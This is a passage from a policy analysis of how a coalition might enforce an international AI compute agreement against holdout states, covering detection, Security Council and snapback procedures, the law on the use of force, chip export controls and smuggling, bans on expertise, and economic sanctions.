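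The improvement depends on the indicators being independent. A thermal image and a power reading may both show only that a site uses a lot of electricity. If half of the innocent sites that triggered the first indicator also triggered the second, two alarms would be correct only 40 percent of the time. The Curveball reports were an extreme case, because a hundred reports from one man were little better evidence than one report.

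The starting figure of 5 percent also matters. If a government has announced a prohibited project and has only a few sites large enough for it, the coalition might reasonably start at 50 percent for each site. One alarm would then be right 89 percent of the time. But in 2002 many analysts were already almost certain that Iraq had banned weapons, so weak evidence looked like confirmation.

The coalition may not have time to wait for more evidence. Daley says that detection after a model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". A state with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days, so a second indicator that took six weeks would arrive after the model was finished.

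### Whether anyone can prove that a project does not exist

By the same calculation, about 770 of the 1,000 sites would trigger neither indicator, and about two of those would be prohibited. Any one of the 770 is very probably permitted, but the coalition could not conclude that all of them are.

Daley concludes that "we will not prove the negative", and that governments have to decide politically how much doubt to accept. His example is the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from the science, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley thinks AI could make such disputes worse. States fear that inspectors will learn their secrets, so they restrict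 access, and the remaining doubt leads the other side to demand more access.

An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, goes further and calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that treaties can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology. That is a fair objection to counting capabilities, but a compute agreement would count chips. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, emphasise how much AI could add to a state's power, which would make even a small chance of a rival's secret project hard to accept.

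Others think the difficulty is exaggerated. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies, with access to code, messages and records of computing use. Auditors would also review chipmakers' production and sales records, and satellite images and electricity data would provide an extra check. The article argues that these measures, which need no new technology, would make a large hidden project very difficult. This is probably right for members that cooperate, but the argument depends on physical access. For a state that revokes that access, the article relies on export controls and sabotage rather than better monitoring.

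The coalition could still give a holdout the chance to clear up a suspicion. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting an explanation, then investigating the site more closely. The coalition could direct more satellites and analysts at the site on its own, but it would need the state's consent to inspect it or to have the chips switched off in the meantime. Nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and the coalition might do the same. Iraq is a reason for caution, because the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to believe he might still have weapons of mass destruction, although he had none. A holdout might likewise refuse inspection to protect military secrets, or to make its rivals think its AI is further ahead than it is.

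## Deciding that a line has been crossed and who may respond

The coalition will rarely have proof of what a holdout is doing, so somebody has to decide when the evidence is strong enough and what other states may then do. Deciding can take longer than the project. The UN Security Council needed more than three years to impose sanctions on North Korea, but a large training run might take a month.

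A compute agreement could refer each case to the Security Council, give the decision to a small council of its own, or set penalties that take effect unless someone blocks them. The designs differ mainly in who can prevent a response.

| Design | What it takes to act | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Any of the five permanent members, or any seven members that withhold their votes |
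| Executive Council in the MIRI draft | Agreement between the United States and China | Either of them |
| Council in an earlier version of that draft | A majority of 15 members | No single state |
| Snapback, as in the Iran deal | A complaint from one participant | Nine Council members voting to keep sanctions lifted, with no veto |

### Referral and consensus

Only the Security Council can impose binding duties on a state that never joined the agreement. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can order sanctions or authorise force once it finds a threat to international peace, even if the state has broken no treaty. If the United States and China led the coalition, the other vetoes would belong to Britain, France and Russia. The Council might then act quickly against a small state with no powerful allies, but it could not act against a permanent member, which would veto the resolution.

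The MIRI draft would keep most decisions inside the coalition. A member first raises its concern with the accused state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not resolve the concern, the Executive Council can order more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions. Five days is half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a similar explanation, but a large cluster could pass the draft's training ceiling within hours.

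Because the Executive Council works by consensus, it could not rule against the United States or China without that government's agreement. Sending inspectors to a suspected site at short notice also requires consensus. The earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave five council seats to the permanent members of the Security Council and filled the other ten by election. Under that version, a majority could have ordered an inspection in either country. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council as quicker to adapt and closer to the balance of power in AI. It is also probably the only kind that both governments would accept.

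### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Its negotiators expected that Russia or China might veto any attempt to restore the sanctions. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, the sanctions would therefore return automatically if a participant complained of "significant non-performance", unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A veto of that resolution would restore the sanctions.

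Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) describes most of the steps:

1. On 28 August the three governments notified the Council that Iran was in breach. They cited a stock of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the deal's limit, and Iran's restrictions on inspectors. They had offered a delay if Iran restored access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.
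2. On 8 September South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.
3. On 10 September the IAEA announced an agreement with Iran on resuming cooperation. It contained no deadlines, and the Europeans did not withdraw their complaint.
4. On 19 September the resolution failed. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and two abstained.
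5. On 26 September China and Russia proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same margin.
6. On 27 September the sanctions returned.

Neither resolution came near the nine votes it needed, so no permanent member had to use its veto. Britain later said, according to a United Nations transcript, that six older Council resolutions had come back into force. Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that these resolutions restored a ban on uranium enrichment in Iran.

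China, Russia and Iran had rejected the complaint as "null and void" on 2 September. They argued that the Europeans had lost the right to make it by siding with the United States after it left the deal, keeping some national sanctions on Iran, and not first trying the deal's other remedies. After the vote on 26 September, a Russian envoy told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", RFE/RL (2025) reported.

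When the United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal, 13 of the Security Council's 15 members opposed it. The European parties had a better claim because they had never left. A compute agreement with such a trigger would need to specify whether a member that has itself broken the rules can still use it.

Snapback formally restored the sanctions but could not make Russia and China help enforce them. The restored resolutions provided for a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to investigate violations. The UN secretary-general proposed experts, but the Council's members never approved them. By August 2026, the dispute had left the Council's committees without agreed leaders for eight months (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*).

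On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the Iran sanctions panel's mandate, which 11 Council members supported (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). According to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, Russia argued that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025, so the Council had no legal basis to discuss Iran's nuclear programme. France suggested it would look for other ways to enforce the sanctions. One option was a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one 11 states had formed for North Korea.

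The negotiators had thus protected the sanctions from a veto, but had not protected the investigators from one. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* pointed out that the sanctions committee has no fixed term, whereas the panel needed a new vote after a year. A compute agreement could restart the monitoring together with the penalties and continue both until members voted to end them, though that would still not oblige a reluctant government to search its own ports.

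A compute agreement would also need a trigger much faster than 30 days. The trigger could be a fact that is hard to dispute, such as the expulsion of inspectors, instead of a judgement about what a state's chips are computing. Automatic penalties make most sense when the coalition can undo them. If an alarm turns out to be false, members can resume chip deliveries, but they cannot undo the bombing of a data centre, so force should require an explicit decision.

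### What the law allows short of force

A treaty does not bind a state that never accepted it, so the coalition's own procedures settle only what its members owe one another. General international law governs what members may do to an outsider, and its rules differ greatly among three kinds of response.

| Response | Examples | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly but lawful acts, which lawyers call retorsion | Refusing to sell chips, denying visas, ending aid | Nothing, unless the responding state has promised otherwise, for instance in a trade agreement |
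| Countermeasures | Freezing a central bank's assets, suspending an aviation treaty | An earlier breach of a duty owed to the responding state |
| Force | Bombing or seizing a data centre | Security Council authority or self-defence |

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001. A countermeasure must be proportionate and must not involve force. The injured state should first call on the other state to comply, and must end the countermeasure once that state complies.

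A member that trains a prohibited model during its notice period breaches a duty to all the other members, since the Commission treats disarmament as an area where one state's breach can injure every other party. The other members could suspend some of their obligations to that state, and could keep them suspended after it left if it had not made amends.

A state that never joined owes the members no such duty. The coalition might argue that the state had violated the general duty to prevent serious harm across borders, which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied to greenhouse gas emissions in 2025. No court has applied that duty to AI training, and the state would reply that the harm was speculative. So the coalition would have more legal options against a member that cheated than against a state that never joined, even if both were training the same model.

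### Whether building an AI system could be an armed attack

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise it, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments think a state may also strike first when an attack is imminent. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

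Supporters of a strike would start with the scale of the danger. As an article in Just Security notes, the ICJ has held that the rules on force apply to any weapon, whatever its technology. The court judges whether an armed attack has occurred largely by scale and effects. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If a holdout were about to create such a system, the danger would be far greater than that of any conventional attack.

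They would then argue about timing. Britain and the United States have both said that imminence depends partly on whether the defender is likely to get another chance to act. Because a finished model is easy to copy, the last chance may come while it is still in training, months before it harms anyone. On this view, a government that waited for visible preparations for an attack would have given up its right to defend itself.

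The other side would reply that acquiring a dangerous capability is not an attack. In 1986 the ICJ held that international law limits a state's armaments only through rules the state has accepted. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council condemned the strike unanimously. If building a nuclear reactor that might supply a bomb was not an armed attack, it is hard to see why building a data centre would be.

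The disaster MIRI fears most is an accident, which makes self-defence harder to claim. The holdout's government would expect its AI to obey, and would probably die with everyone else if the AI did not. Self-defence is a response to an attacker, and a state whose reactor explodes has not attacked its neighbours. International law has a separate plea of necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act that is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. The International Law Commission's examples include Britain's bombing of the wrecked oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* in 1967 to limit a spill. But the plea cannot excuse aggression against another state.

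Under current law, the case against a strike is stronger. That would change if the coalition had evidence that the holdout planned to use its AI to attack, for example by disabling another country's defences. The coalition could then make an ordinary claim of self-defence, with the usual argument over how close the attack was. Fear that the holdout might lose control of its system would not be enough.

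Governments do not always follow this reading. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for protective actions. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence, though many international lawyers called the strikes unlawful. The strikes show that powerful states will sometimes use force against a weapons programme before it produces a weapon, but they do not show that such force is legal.

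Legal work on AI still concentrates on regulation. Koh and Walton (2026), in the *Just Security* article *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, treat technology executives' warnings as a reason for urgent international efforts to regulate AI. They do not regard AI as a weapon, because it has so many other uses. The Security Council could remove much of the doubt by declaring in advance that training above a certain limit threatens international peace. It would still have to authorise force separately, and a permanent member could veto either step.

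### What Article XII of the MIRI draft permits

Under Article XII, any member may take protective actions before a superintelligence exists if there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is conducting activities aimed at superintelligence, or "imminently intends" to. The article cites Article 51 of the UN Charter as the basis for this right. The member does not need the Executive Council's approval first, so the council's veto rules apply to inspections and sanctions but not to a military strike.

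Article XII's evidence standard is lower than it looks. It requires only that a superintelligence project be imminent, whereas the law of self-defence requires an imminent attack. Because the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, credible evidence of a training run at twice the compute ceiling would meet the standard, even though existing models have used more compute than that.

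Several conditions limit what the member can do next:

- **Necessity and proportionality.** The action has to be a necessary and proportionate last resort. Except in emergencies, trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council should come first.
- **Public statement.** At the start, or as soon as security permits, the member explains its purpose, identifies its targets and states the conditions under which it will stop.
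- **Termination.** The action ends when the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or when the acting member decides that the threat has passed.
- **No reprisals.** Other members agree not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements, or to treat it as aggression.
- **Later review.** The Executive Council examines every action. If it finds one unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose extra monitoring on the member responsible, take away AI hardware or call for sanctions.

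The emergency exception could easily apply in most cases, because a large cluster can finish a prohibited run before sanctions have any effect. The public statement also falls short of what the UN Charter requires. A state that relies on Article 51 must immediately report its action to the Security Council, and may continue only until the Council has taken the necessary measures. The draft includes neither the reporting duty nor the limit.

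The promise of no reprisals binds only the states that make it, and those states cannot give one another the right to attack a non-member. If attacked, a non-member would keep its right to defend itself and to ask its allies for help, and states outside the agreement could impose sanctions on the attacker.

A former member is a harder case, because it once accepted Article XII, and Article XV keeps former members subject to protective actions. The coalition could argue that the state had consented to these actions. The state could reply that it withdrew its consent when it left, and that under Article 103 of the UN Charter, duties under the Charter prevail over those in any other treaty. The Charter argument is probably stronger, since states cannot use a treaty to exempt themselves from the ban on aggression.

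### The danger of a pretext

Governments that had other reasons to want a rival's data centres destroyed would find the authority to bomb them useful, since the same site might serve the rival's banks, weapons designers and most successful companies. The invasion of Iraq, which was justified by claims about weapons that did not exist, also overthrew the country's government.

Article XII prohibits using protective actions as a cover for seizing territory or resources, changing a government or pursuing wider military aims. It also prohibits permanent occupation but allows temporary occupation. Members have to limit harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves the attacker considerable discretion. The list of forbidden motives omits commercial advantage, perhaps the most likely temptation for two countries competing in AI, but the general rule that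 actions serve only to prevent superintelligence would cover it.

Scher and colleagues argue that writing this power down is safer than leaving it unspoken. States would act anyway if they feared for their survival, and a clear threat is more likely to deter a holdout. Written limits also give other members a standard for judging an attack. The drawback is that a government looking for an excuse to attack could justify it in the agreement's own legal terms, and the other members would already have promised not to retaliate.

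The safeguards depend heavily on the review, which is weak in the cases that matter most. The Executive Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably veto a finding that it had misused the power. In the earlier version of the draft, a majority of the 15-member council could have made such a finding, and the council would have reported to all the members. The public statement also does not have to include evidence. Members could require the attacker to give its evidence to the Coalition Technical Body in confidence, before the strike if there was time.

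They could also bar the attacker from voting on its own conduct. But with only the United States and China on the council, each would be the sole judge of the other's strikes. A panel of other members would be more credible, though neither power has an obvious reason to accept one.

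## Cutting off chips, tools, cloud access and expertise

A coalition can immediately stop selling chips to a holdout, without a Security Council vote. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, so there are four years of evidence on how well such restrictions work.

### Where the coalition could cut the supply

| Supply | Who controls it in 2026 | When a cut-off starts to hurt | Substitutes |
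|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the most advanced type | After years, or sooner if ASML also stops servicing | Older machines, used in several passes |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), with SMIC the leading Chinese firm | After months, once stocks run out | SMIC, at lower quality |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | After months, once stocks run out | CXMT (China), smuggling |
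| Finished chips | Nvidia and a few other American designers, Huawei in China | At once for new capacity, but existing chips keep working | Smuggling, Huawei |
| Spare parts and repairs | Chip and server makers | Gradually, as chips fail | Parts from broken machines, local engineers |
| Rented computing | Data centre operators, many of them American | Within hours of an operator closing the account | Other operators, front companies |
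| Researchers | Universities and companies in a few countries | Over years | Local graduates, published research, released models |

ASML has never sold China a machine that prints with extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC instead prints the finest layers in several passes with older machines, which is slower and ruins more chips. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts SMIC's limit at the 7-nanometre generation and an early version of the 5-nanometre one. TSMC was mass-producing 7-nanometre chips by 2018 and 5-nanometre chips by 2020. SMIC can still make such chips in quantity. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. It also found that Huawei was still using a stock of processors made by TSMC, so cutting off supply can take a long time to affect the buyer.

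Memory is now China's main bottleneck in making AI chips. An AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory beside its processor, and Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output of computing power could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Futurum, however, expects Chinese memory makers to catch up in 2028. Either way, a coalition that included South Korea could hurt China's AI chip production more in the next two years by withholding memory than by withholding lithography machines.

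Little is known about spare parts. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips, but nobody outside China knows how well other engineers can repair one.

### The American rules and the responses to them

The United States has changed its chip rules almost every year. ChinaTalk and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describe most of the steps:

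| Date | Rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts chips that exceed limits on both calculation and data transfer, along with chipmaking tools | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, which calculate as fast but exchange data more slowly |
| October 2023 | Covers those chips too | Nvidia sells about 1.5 million H20s, with 15 percent of the H200's calculating power, and smuggling grows |
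| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Chinese firms use up stocks and expand their own production |
| January 2025 | Sets up worldwide licensing for chips and some model weights | The Trump administration drops it in May, before most of it applies |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Washington relents in July, but China then restricts H20 imports itself |
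| January 2026 | Allows some sales of the more powerful H200 | Chinese orders wait for approval |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese use of chips in other countries | Chinese developers expect delays |

At first companies designed the best chip the rules allowed. Aarne and Petrie think the October 2023 definitions finally covered the right chips, after which smuggling replaced the legal workarounds. One useful chip, the H20, still fell outside those definitions. It calculates slowly but has plenty of fast memory, so it runs models well, and running models is now a large part of training them by reinforcement learning.

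In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Under the rule, as published in the Federal Register, a seller may ship to China no more than half the volume it ships to American customers, and an outside laboratory must test every shipment. The buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. A coalition that wanted to sell some chips to a state outside the agreement could copy these conditions, but once the chips arrived, it would have to rely on the buyer to comply.

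ChinaTalk added up the computing power that Chinese organisations could use, counting chips in other countries:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese firms | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
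| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

On these figures, smuggling and foreign rental supplied about half of China's computing power. The controls covered finished chips much better than they covered the ways around a sales ban. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this is because export controls rely on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop the banned customer from renting it. The controls themselves provide no way to do any of this.

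### How smugglers moved the chips

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025 is higher than ChinaTalk's, but the ranges overlap heavily. For 2024 alone, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Some of the evidence is also rough. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, whose claimed stocks implied about 100,000 H100s.

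Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts from public allegations of smuggling, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of that total. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s, through a front company. Journalists found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centres. Courts have yet to test most of these claims, and some of the chips may never have reached China. To estimate undetected smuggling, Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips, and most of the uncertainty in its estimate comes from this guess.

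Trade records provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Other chips may have reached their users more directly. C4ADS (2026), an American group that traces illicit trade, identified purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes as one of three likely routes.

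Prosecutions may deter other smugglers, but they usually come too late to affect the holdout's training, and the holdout keeps the chips. In October 2026, police arrested the owner of a Californian server business on charges of sending more than $300 million of servers to China with false paperwork. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that report their location, notes that investigators in this and similar cases reconstructed the route months or years afterwards.

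A coalition should be better at stopping chip smuggling than the United States has been alone. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so smugglers have needed to deceive only the exporting and transit countries. If China belonged to the coalition, its police would also be looking for smugglers, and registers would show which chips were missing.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import an H100 can send its code to a data centre in Malaysia and train a model there. ChinaTalk doubts that China could use its rented chips for very large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The delay would matter if a company split one run between China and Malaysia, but not if the whole run stayed inside one data centre.

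The rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. It also covers chips already installed abroad if the operator starts using them for such customers. Data centres that served Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

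The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, an American measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s in one data centre or a group of linked ones. At the speeds assumed earlier, 760 H100s would pass the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 38 days. The threshold would be far too loose for that draft, though it rules out frontier training. A customer could also rent from several unconnected sites, each below the threshold.

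The early effects are uncertain. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new rule may not cut off all of that power, since it allows smaller rentals and some operators may get licences. The same article reports that the rule could delay the next flagship model from Z.AI, another developer, into 2027.

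### What the controls slowed and what they stimulated

The controls have held back Chinese hardware. Huawei's best chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Producing more chips would not close the gap soon. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, and calculated that their total computing power would still fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent.

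The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap between their chips. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best models with public weights, many of them Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed models, so the gap has probably not widened. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the leading Chinese and American models are only 2.7 percent apart in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. That figure is less informative because models can have similar scores when both are close to a test's maximum.

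Nobody can say how close China would be without the controls. It bought good chips legally for a year after the controls began, and later rented and smuggled many more. Chinese developers also learned from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. American officials accused Moonshot of using both distillation and controlled Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American models in July 2026 (Yu 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*). Better safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the delay at Z.AI.

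This suggests that denial might slow a holdout more than it has slowed China. If the coalition stopped training more capable models, a holdout could reach members' existing level by copying, but would have to make further progress alone. The coalition would also need to keep the holdout from sending large numbers of questions to members' best models.

The controls also stimulated the Chinese chip industry they were meant to hold back. Futurum estimates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion in late 2025. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, since China wanted its own chip industry before 2022 and demand for AI chips rose everywhere. But the effect may be hard to reverse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that selling H200s to China helps Chinese developers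 in the short term and does not appear to change China's plans to replace American chips. Likewise, if a coalition cut off a large country over a false alarm, that country might keep building chip factories after sales resumed. This risk is small for most countries, because an advanced chip industry takes decades and huge sums to build.

### CoCom and the trade with Russia

The closest precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. It had no founding treaty and eventually grew to 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. Members kept shared lists of controlled goods, and any member could block an exception that another requested.

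CoCom helped keep the Soviet Union years behind in computers and microelectronics, though central planning probably did as much. The Soviets responded by copying, and from the late 1960s they based their main family of computers on IBM's System/360. Copying kept Soviet engineers a generation behind, but it gave the armed forces machines good enough for many purposes.

Allies also put their own trade first. In 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter rules that CoCom then applied to China. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway used false export papers to sell machines for making quieter submarine propellers to a Leningrad shipyard. The United States found out only after the machines were running. CoCom lasted as long as it did because its members feared the same enemy. A compute agreement would need China and the United States to keep fearing a holdout's AI more than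 they feared each other.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Japan and other economies banned exports of many electronic parts to Russia. Its imports fell sharply, then largely recovered within a year as traders sent goods through China, Hong Kong, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia. Russia paid more for its chips but kept building missiles with Western parts. Many of those parts cost a few dollars and also go into cars and household appliances, so their makers could not track every buyer.

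AI chips should be easier to control, since each costs tens of thousands of dollars and few companies make them. But Nover's *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia* reports that an Indian pharmaceutical company sold Russian buyers more than 1,000 Dell servers containing H100s between April and August 2024. If each server held the usual eight chips, the buyers got about 8,000 H100s, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a year.

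### The ban on helping foreign projects

The MIRI draft would also keep expertise from a holdout state. Under Article VIII, members would make it illegal for their citizens and companies to help prohibited research anywhere in the world, including through funding, teaching or equipment. MIRI wants researchers to know that they could face arrest even if they move to a state outside the agreement. Members would interview researchers and discourage those with sensitive knowledge from travelling to such a state. They would also pay for former AI developers to work on safer research, which would make these developers more expensive for a holdout to hire.

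There is some precedent both for restricting whom experts may help and for paying them to do other work. The American export rules of October 2022 required US citizens to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China, and within days ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. From 1994 a centre in Moscow, funded largely by the United States, Europe and Japan, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work. This gave them a reason to stay, though it is hard to know how many would otherwise have worked for Iran or North Korea.

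Emigration is the hardest problem for the ban. A member can arrest a researcher who comes home, but a holdout will not hand over someone it has just recruited. Many researchers in American and European laboratories are foreign citizens and might return to a holdout that is their home country. International human rights law gives people the right to leave any country, with exceptions for national security, but a government that used those exceptions to stop thousands of programmers from leaving would be restricting emigration much as the Soviet Union did.

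A few experts can make a large difference. Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s and used them to start its enrichment programme. Liang Mong-song, who had helped develop TSMC's manufacturing processes, became joint head of SMIC in 2017. Both men still needed large organisations and years of work, so a few researchers moving to the holdout need not be decisive if it lacks chips.

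Publication is harder to police than travel, because a paper posted by one member's university helps every holdout. Governments have had trouble stopping publication before. In 1995 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann got around export controls on his encryption software by publishing its source code as a book, which people abroad could scan. A ban on publishing would also need to cover AI research that looks harmless, since a more efficient way to train a medical model may work equally well for a dangerous one. Widening the ban in this way would stop more ordinary science.

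Governments can restrict a model that exists only on a company's servers, but they cannot withdraw one whose weights people have already downloaded. In 2026 the United States required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). A holdout could also publish the weights of its own models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 had set off a debate in Silicon Valley over banning Chinese models with public weights. A commentary republished by ChinaTechNews, *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), objected that a national ban would leave everyone else free to use them. A coalition ban would cover more countries, but it would need to stop members' developers from releasing their best weights before the agreement took effect,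 or a holdout would start only about four months behind the frontier.

### Which holdouts denial could stop

Denial works best against a state with few chips and little money. Even then, it cannot keep the state below the MIRI ceiling, because 1,000 H100s would exceed that in a month, and smugglers probably took over 500 times as many chips to China. Denial could more realistically prevent a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year, which takes about 8,000 H100s. Many governments could afford the roughly $250 million these would cost before smugglers' fees, and the servers sent to Russia may have contained that many. The coalition would therefore need to stop shipments of this size and keep experienced researchers away from the chips that got through.

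A middle power that seizes 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a 10^26 FLOP run before a cutoff had any effect. The cutoff would only delay its larger runs. To perform 10^28 FLOP in a year, the state would need about 700,000 more chips, slightly more than Epoch AI estimates were smuggled to China in total through 2025. Without them, the run would take eight years, or less if the state's researchers found more efficient methods. The coalition would probably gain several years if the dangerous level of training is near 10^28 FLOP, but almost no time if it is near 10^26.

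Denial would barely affect China in the first year, since it has roughly two million H100-equivalents at home and makes more. After that, losing access to memory and to servicing for its chipmaking tools would slow the growth of its computing power, perhaps for several years. Denial would be even less effective against the United States, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips, Micron makes high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC has a plant in Arizona. Washington could also retaliate by halting new production of ASML's most advanced machines, since their light sources come from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego.

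## Applying economic sanctions

Economic sanctions are meant to make a holdout choose to stop building a prohibited system, whereas chip controls are meant to prevent it from building one. The coalition could ban the state's exports, freeze its assets abroad and shut its banks out of international payments, then offer to lift these measures once the project ended. Governments have used such measures many hundreds of times in the past century, and researchers' estimates of how often the target gave in range from about 4 percent to 56 percent.

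### How often targets give in

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, studied 174 cases from 1914 to 2000. They split these into 204 observations because some had several targets or aims that changed over time. They scored each observation out of four for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted, and again for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a modest contribution to a partly reached goal would qualify. By that standard, sanctions succeeded in 34 percent of the observations.

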